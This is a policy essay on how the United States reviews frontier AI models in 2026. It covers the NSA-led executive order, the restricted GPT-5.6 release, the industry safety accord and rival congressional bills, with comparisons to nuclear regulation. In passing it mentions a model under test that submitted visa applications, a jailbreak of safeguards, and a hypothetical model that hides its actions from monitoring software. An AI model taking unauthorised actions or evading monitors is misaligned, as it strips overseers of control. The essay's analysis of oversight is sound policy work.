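The United States has no civilian regulator for AI. When President Trump set up a government review of the most capable commercial models in June 2026, he gave the central judgment to the director of the NSA. The White House had invited AI executives to watch him sign a nearly identical order in late May, but abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

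### What Trump ordered

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. The order gave three bodies 60 days to design the review: the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Defense Department) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks.

The order required officials to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination, but the wording leaves open whether he only sets the threshold or also applies it to each model. Developers see the test results "as appropriate".

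The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework with these steps:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on is covered.
2. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

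The 30-day limit protects developers less than it seems to, because it covers only the period before a model's release to trusted partners. Trump set no limit on how long those partners may have the model before its public release.

He added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But he left every agency the powers it already had under other laws, and those powers mattered within weeks.

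| Body | Designing the test and framework | Deciding what is covered |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Shares responsibility | Its director decides |
| CISA | Shares responsibility | Consulted |
| Treasury | Shares responsibility | Not listed |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| Commerce Department, through its standards agency | Consulted | Not listed |

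The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, is the government's civilian office for testing AI models. It works under voluntary agreements with developers. On May 5 it announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to submit new models for review before release, according to a news digest by SEN-X (2026), a technology site. Trump's order does not mention CAISI. It does not change those agreements, but it gives CAISI no decisions to make.

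### GPT-5.6 goes through a review

The best-documented review since then is of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic's experience earlier that month explains much of what OpenAI did. In early June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the controls but took the models offline.

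The government was concerned about a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that researchers could get the same behavior from other models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that the work was routine defensive research. It then retrained the software that screens requests. CAISI confirmed that the new version blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of attempts, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to Techopedia.

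GPT-5.6 came in three versions, of which Sol was the most powerful. Its release went as follows:

1. **Preview for the government.** OpenAI showed officials its plans and what the models could do. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly telephoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and warned him not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without approval.
2. **The request.** Two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser, asked OpenAI to start with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.
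3. **Limited release.** On June 26 about 20 companies got access. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Altman was blunter with his staff, telling them that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", as McNeal reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026).
4. **Testing and approval.** The government ran more tests, and the Commerce Department then approved a wider release, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*.
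5. **Public launch.** OpenAI announced the launch on July 7 and opened the models to everyone on July 9, two weeks after news of the request came out.

GPT-5.6 went through something like the trusted-partner stage in Trump's order, which the government improvised before the official version existed. AlgeriaTech, a news site, describes it as the first model to go through the channel that the order created, but officials did not finish the framework until August. The approval also came from the Commerce Department, which the order lists only as one of the bodies to consult, and reports of the release do not mention a ruling by the NSA's director.

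### Is the review still voluntary?

The review is legally voluntary. OpenAI could have refused the request, and it described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But it had just watched the government force a competitor's best models offline, and a cabinet secretary had reportedly told its chief executive not to go ahead without approval. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

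Several commentators concluded that the program was voluntary only in name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June blog post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), called it a de facto involuntary system of licensing or preapproval. Conner (2026) also called it de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's "current approach".

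Hashim and colleagues are right about June and July, when a leading American developer could not count on releasing its strongest model against the government's wishes. The evidence since August is thinner. They make their point in passing and cite no recent case of officials holding a model back. The framework itself might settle the matter, but when the White House announced on August 3 that it was finished, officials did not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October Conner was still asking which models it covered.

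Review will most likely remain formally optional but become close to compulsory for the few companies with the strongest models. The government can threaten these companies with export controls, and some of them also want its business. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that technology companies were proposing safety measures partly to keep winning federal contracts. A developer in China that publishes its model weights does not have these reasons to cooperate.

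Informal approval can also be harder on a company than formal licensing. The NRC has to judge a reactor against published rules and explain any refusal, which the applicant can challenge in court. OpenAI had received only a request, so it had no refusal to appeal, and Trump's order gives nobody a right to enforce its terms. Members of Congress criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". But the informal process took two weeks, and formal licensing would probably have taken much longer.

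### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump signed a second order, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). At about the same time, he reached a more important agreement with the industry. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

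The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding rules.

To carry out the accord, the administration set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. At a meeting on October 15, the Force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological and dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". It discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according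 to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines until the Force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
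| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

Each company is supposed to hire its own auditor a month before there are standards to audit against, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

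Clayton may also let the companies set up a body to regulate themselves, as Daws reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026). Nuclear utilities set up a similar body after Three Mile Island, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and shares lessons from accidents. It is widely credited with improving how the plants run. But a utility that ignored the institute still answered to the NRC, which could close its plant, and the AI companies have no such regulator.

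Unlike the June order, which dealt mostly with what a hostile user could do with a model, the accord also covers whether the developer can control it. The first incident the Force dealt with was a control problem, in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications.

The Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the Force, is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Michael is also the Pentagon official who handled the failed contract talks with Anthropic. Companies would therefore be reporting their mistakes to a senior official of a department that buys their models, and Anthropic would be reporting to its opponent in court. American aviation avoids this problem by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect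 their confidential safety reports.

### The NSA as user and judge

The AEC judged the safety of reactors while trying to get them built. The NSA does not have quite that conflict, because it is not responsible for promoting the AI industry, but it does use the models it judges, reportedly including Mythos in its work on Chinese networks. The NSA's director has also normally led Cyber Command, which carries out the military's cyber operations.

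That experience is the main reason for giving the NSA the job. People who find and use software flaws for a living can tell whether a model's discovery would help a real attacker or only looks impressive. In the 1950s congressional staff advised against splitting the AEC because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit experts, and a new AI regulator would have the same difficulty. The NSA also knows which attacks foreign governments are attempting, while the NRC has to ask other agencies about threats. Secret tests also have an advantage over public ones, because developers cannot train a model to do well or badly on questions they have not seen.

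The order also let the government start without waiting for Congress. The agencies finished their framework in two months, but secrecy prevents outsiders from judging its quality.

The test's most obvious weakness is that it covers only cyber capabilities. A model could fall below the threshold and still help someone make a biological weapon, or deceive the people running it. The NSA has no special expertise in either problem. The Force's request for a report on both suggests that the administration knows the June order was too narrow.

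The secrecy also goes further than it needs to. Publishing the test questions would spoil the test, and attackers might use an exact threshold to identify which models are worth stealing. Neither concern applies to publishing the procedure, including who decides, how long it takes, and what a developer can do if it disagrees. The NRC also keeps the details of its design basis threat secret, but it took public comment on the general rule.

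The NSA's interest in access is harder to deal with. If the director decides a model is covered, the framework invites its developer to give the government the model up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. A high rating may therefore get the NSA a new tool early and keep it from adversaries for longer. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the model, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether those limits keep the NSA from using the model in its own operations.

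Software flaws raise the same question. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with advice from the NSA and others, that would use AI to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* warns that the NSA and other agencies will control the flaws and decide whether anyone fixes them. This goes beyond the order's text, which puts the Treasury in charge and is about distributing patches. But the text does not require the NSA to hand over every flaw it learns about, and the agency has kept some secret before. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years before warning the company. The NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw was stolen, and hackers used it in a May 2017 attack that disrupted British hospitals, two months after Microsoft issued a patch. In January 2020, however, the agency told Microsoft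 about another serious Windows flaw and publicly urged users to install the patch.

The NSA's conflict of interest could distort its judgment in a different direction from the AEC's. The AEC had a reason to approve reactors too easily, whereas the NSA has a reason to restrict the release of a powerful model to others. It has little reason to object when a company builds one, since it can expect to use the model itself. The weapons plants are a closer nuclear parallel, because the government exempted them from the outside checks it imposed on utilities. The order's review of new models likewise does not restrict how the military or the NSA uses them.

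In practice, the NSA may have had less influence than the order gives it. In the two cases from June and July, CAISI checked the models and the Commerce Department decided when they could return or go on sale. That is closer to how the NRC handles threats to power plants, where intelligence agencies supply information and a civilian body decides. But the NRC is legally separate from the department that develops nuclear power, while CAISI belongs to a department whose job is to promote American business, including AI exports. In that respect, the Commerce Department is more like the old AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, than the NSA is.

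## Bills and proposals for a civilian AI regulator

The Commerce Department's role in reviewing AI models is informal, but three proposals before Congress would make it permanent: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Under each, a new regulator inside the department would have models evaluated, and the government could block a dangerous one.

### Four designs from Congress

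Of these bills, the FRONTIER Act has changed the most. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the override made it harmful on balance. On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, which would still have blocked some new state laws. Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

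The July text required developers to write safety plans, publish reports on new models and disclose incidents, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. Private firms called independent verification organizations would do the checking. The government would license these firms, but not the models. The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only internally. The revised bill still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. It is therefore unclear what a verifier would measure a model against, beyond the developer's own plan.

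Trahan's office defended private verifiers in the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Private verifiers may well hire faster and pay better, but one that depends on a handful of developers for its business has a reason not to upset them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar plan from OpenAI, points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing might be faster and more independent.

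Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It also uses private verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If officials were slow or undecided, a developer could therefore release its model under FRONTIER but not under MONITOR. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside the companies.

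The SAFE AI Act comes closer to that idea. Its sponsors are the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, making it the only one of the three with support from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them, much as the NRC has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

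The draft also covers how models are built. CAISI could require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They call the draft the strongest of the three. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

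Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington published a framework of principles in October, but no bill text. She is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and will probably chair it when her party takes over Congress in January. Under her framework, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set standards for frontier models. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. The rules would be tighter for models that have dangerous capabilities or can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls.

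| Design | Regulator | Who tests | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | New regulator in Commerce | Private verifiers | The government |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Private verifiers | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | CAISI, in Commerce | Government staff inside the companies | Commerce Secretary |
| Cantwell framework | NIST, in Commerce, sets standards | Government and outside groups | Undecided |

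Only Cantwell's plan comes with an explanation of what security agencies would do. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said that tests of whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need "national security expertise". Outside testers might be better at detecting whether AI agents deceive their operators. This division is sensible because nuclear testing requires secrets that only the weapons program has, while testing for deception doesn't require a clearance. The aide said the enforcement mechanism was still to be worked out and could include civil or criminal penalties.

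### Military and government models

Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills does not mention an exemption for military or government-run AI, and neither does the sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). But a law can leave the government out without saying so. The official purpose of the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* is to oversee frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". A company that sells a model to the Pentagon is plainly engaged in commerce, but the NSA probably would not be if it trained a model on its own computers for its own analysts.

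Courts also presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court applied that presumption to the Postal Service in 2019. Congress overrode it in the Atomic Energy Act by listing federal agencies among the "persons" who needed licences, but excluded the AEC by name. An AI bill that regulates "persons" who develop frontier models, without mentioning federal agencies, would therefore probably cover Anthropic and OpenAI but not a government laboratory doing the same work.

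A commercial model copied onto a classified network is a harder case. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so the public version of a model stays under the civilian rules even if an army uses the same model. But a company could deliver a separate military version outside those rules.

### Is an office inside Commerce independent?

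In 1974 Congress wanted to separate licensing from everything else the AEC did. It also wanted a regulator that did not take orders from a cabinet secretary, so it created a commission whose members had fixed terms and whom the president could dismiss only for cause. The AEC had already been a commission of five members with fixed terms, but this independence had not made it a credible judge of reactors it was trying to get built.

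Commerce does not build frontier models or run weapons programs, so its conflict of interest is milder than the AEC's. But it does promote American industry. In July 2025 President Trump told it to set up a program to export American AI systems, and the next month the government agreed to convert chip subsidies and other funds into a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. The three bills would keep regulation away from the weapons agencies, as Congress did in 1974, but leave it in a department that also promotes the industry.

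So far, promoting the industry has not made Commerce timid about regulating it, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June. But its decisions that month depended heavily on one secretary, and his successor could be just as free to do nothing. The AEC's record suggests that promotion tends to affect smaller decisions that outsiders would find hard to see, such as which research to fund and which doubts to treat as urgent.

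The regulator's legal position inside the department therefore matters. Under the June predecessor to FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary would have chosen the head of CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. A head whom the secretary appoints and can replace is not independent in the sense Congress meant in 1974, even if the agency's testers are good.

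Congress has created independent regulators inside departments before. When it set up DOE in 1977, it placed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission there to regulate interstate electricity and gas, but barred other DOE officials from supervising or directing the commissioners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury, but the law bars the Treasury Secretary from stopping its rules or intervening in its enforcement cases. Drafters could copy either provision into an AI bill without creating a new agency.

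These bills and proposals could not fully restore the 1974 arrangement, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress probably cannot protect an AI commissioner from dismissal by the president. Congress can still prevent a cabinet secretary from editing the commissioner's findings and keep the regulator out of any department that promotes AI.

The Commerce Department was a common choice even before Mythos. In 2024 the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a bipartisan Senate bill, proposed an AI safety review office there. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a separate, cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a department would not have to promote chip makers or exporters unless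 Congress later gave it that job too, but its secretary would still serve at the president's pleasure.

### Putting the builder in charge of testing

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed an independent oversight body that would license advanced models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would instead create a testing program inside the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, participation would be mandatory for developers above a set computing threshold. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

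The bill requires companies to take the test but sets no passing score. DOE would use the results to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress. DOE would also have to suggest ways of managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalization.

DOE is better equipped than Commerce to test AI models, and Congress would not have to build a testing service there from nothing. DOE owns some of the world's fastest computers, and its laboratories employ thousands of scientists with security clearances, including the people who can tell whether a model's answer about warheads is dangerous.

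But DOE also builds AI. In November 2025 Trump ordered it to start the Genesis Mission, which uses the national laboratories' computers and data to train scientific models and AI agents. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia are among its partners. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, DOE would test models from companies that it also works with and buys from. Its own models might be exempt from testing, because the bill's ban applies to deployment in interstate or foreign commerce. The AEC similarly licensed utilities' reactors and inspected its own.

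The 1974 Act lets the NRC order research from DOE's laboratories and pay for it. An AI regulator could easily use DOE's scientists in the same way without letting DOE make the decisions, though it would need enough experts of its own to recognize poor research.

In a 2023 essay for Politico Magazine, Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, argued for nationalizing the most advanced AI and putting it under a commission modelled on the AEC, which would both develop and regulate it. The comparison has some appeal, because in 1946 Congress took a new and dangerous technology from the Army and put civilians in charge of it. But the AEC took over plants the government already owned, while an AI commission would have to buy or seize models from private companies. It would also share the AEC's main defect, because its members would have to judge the safety of systems they were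 responsible for building, as the AEC's commissioners did when they allowed the Detroit breeder reactor to go ahead.

Others want the government to run, or at least direct, a single AI project. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. A single project could guard its models more closely than several competing companies can. It could also stop to fix a problem without an American rival overtaking it. Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued the same year that merging the Western projects would be a mistake, mainly because it would give a few people too much power.

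Such a project would differ from its obvious nuclear precedent, the Naval Reactors program, in two ways. Safety and military performance mostly go together in a submarine reactor, but an AI project created to beat China would have a strong reason to accept a model that was powerful but not fully under control. The AI project would also replace its main product every few months, whereas Naval Reactors has kept improving one type of reactor for decades.

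### Who should lead

Support for binding civilian rules grew considerably after the summer's incidents with AI agents. On September 16 a coalition organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules" and asked the government to set enforceable standards and require independent audits. The groups ranged from Public Citizen, on the left, to the Institute for Family Studies, on the right. They did not name an agency. They make a good case that companies should not set the rules, but they do not show that the regulator has to be separate from the government's own AI programs.

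The weapons plants are evidence that a government department that both needs a technology and judges its safety can neglect problems for years, and that secrecy makes such neglect easier. A civilian regulator can also explain its decisions in public.

People who want security agencies to lead point to the NSA's knowledge of attackers and the NNSA's knowledge of nuclear secrets. Neither agency can share everything it knows with an office that publishes its work. Even Cantwell, whose plan is mostly civilian, joined the Republican senator Mike Rounds in writing to the intelligence director to ask for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defense. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes their letter.

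Security agencies' expertise is a strong reason to have them run some of the tests, but a weaker reason to let them make the decisions, because an agency that wants to use a model may accept faults that would worry everyone else.

Opponents of licensing worry about delay and who would benefit. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that AI companies asking for regulation wanted a cartel protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones. OpenAI's blueprint would require testing by CAISI but would not let CAISI block a release. It relies partly on liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption for companies that followed the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the testing requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

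That warning applies even more to MONITOR, because an understaffed licensing office has to either delay every model or approve some without proper review. Some critics of licensing accept a compromise in which the government can stop a model but doesn't have to approve each one. The Foundation for American Innovation, which had criticized the White House's review as de facto licensing, supported the July bill in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, even though the bill let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model.

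Liability works poorly for the worst cases. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and a court cannot easily compensate anyone for harm from a secret military operation. The argument against licensing is therefore stronger for ordinary commercial models than for the few whose failure could be irreversible.

### When the military wants the model

Suppose that testers find a new model sometimes hides its actions from the software monitoring it. The regulator wants the developer to retrain it. The Defense Department wants it immediately for cyber operations, because it believes that China will soon have something similar. The designs would probably handle the dispute as follows:

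| Design | Who decides | On what record | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Commerce | The verifier's findings and any order to stop | Developer, verifier and Commerce |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | The verifier's findings and an approval or refusal | Developer, verifier and Commerce |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | Government test results | Developer and Commerce |
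| Cantwell framework | Undecided | Tests and audits | Perhaps the public, through risk disclosures |
| Testing inside DOE | Energy Secretary, if anyone | DOE's test results | Developer and DOE |
| AEC-style commission | The commissioners | Internal papers | Whoever the commissioners tell |
| Centralized project | The project's head or the president | Internal papers, probably secret | A few cleared officials |

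Under FRONTIER, the Pentagon would only have to persuade the Commerce Secretary not to issue an order. That decision may leave no document, so Congress could later find it hard to establish that anyone had made it. Under MONITOR, an official would have to put their name on an approval of the model despite the testers' objection. But this requirement applies only if delivering a copy to a classified network counts as a "release". Otherwise, the developer could give the model to the military while the public version awaited approval.

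The SAFE draft covers this gap better because evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it, even internally. The evaluators would probably know about the fault before the Pentagon had a copy. But they could do little if the secretary overruled them, and the president could tell the secretary what to decide.

The June predecessor to FRONTIER included an unusual check that would have let state attorneys general receive non-public information from audits and verification and share enforcement with the federal government. A dispute over a model could therefore have become known outside Washington. The Defense Department would have had good reason to object to sharing a file that described a secret operation, but a state official could learn that a model evaded its monitors without learning what the military planned to do with it.

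Under the DOE program, if the NNSA, which is part of DOE, wanted the model for weapons work and a DOE tester objected, the Energy Secretary could settle the dispute without telling another department. A commission like the AEC would have the same problem with every model it built, because it would also regulate those models.

A president should probably be able to overrule the regulator in a real emergency. The law on nuclear exports allows this, but to approve the Tarapur fuel, Carter had to sign an order, give his reasons and face a vote in Congress. An AI law could similarly require the regulator to write down its objection, and the president to answer it in writing and notify named committees within a few days. Operational details could go in a secret annex. Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor the SAFE sponsors' statement mentions a procedure like this.

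A bill would also have to settle which order a company must obey if two agencies contradict each other. For example, the Commerce Department might order a developer to withhold a model while the Pentagon demands it under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do with Claude.
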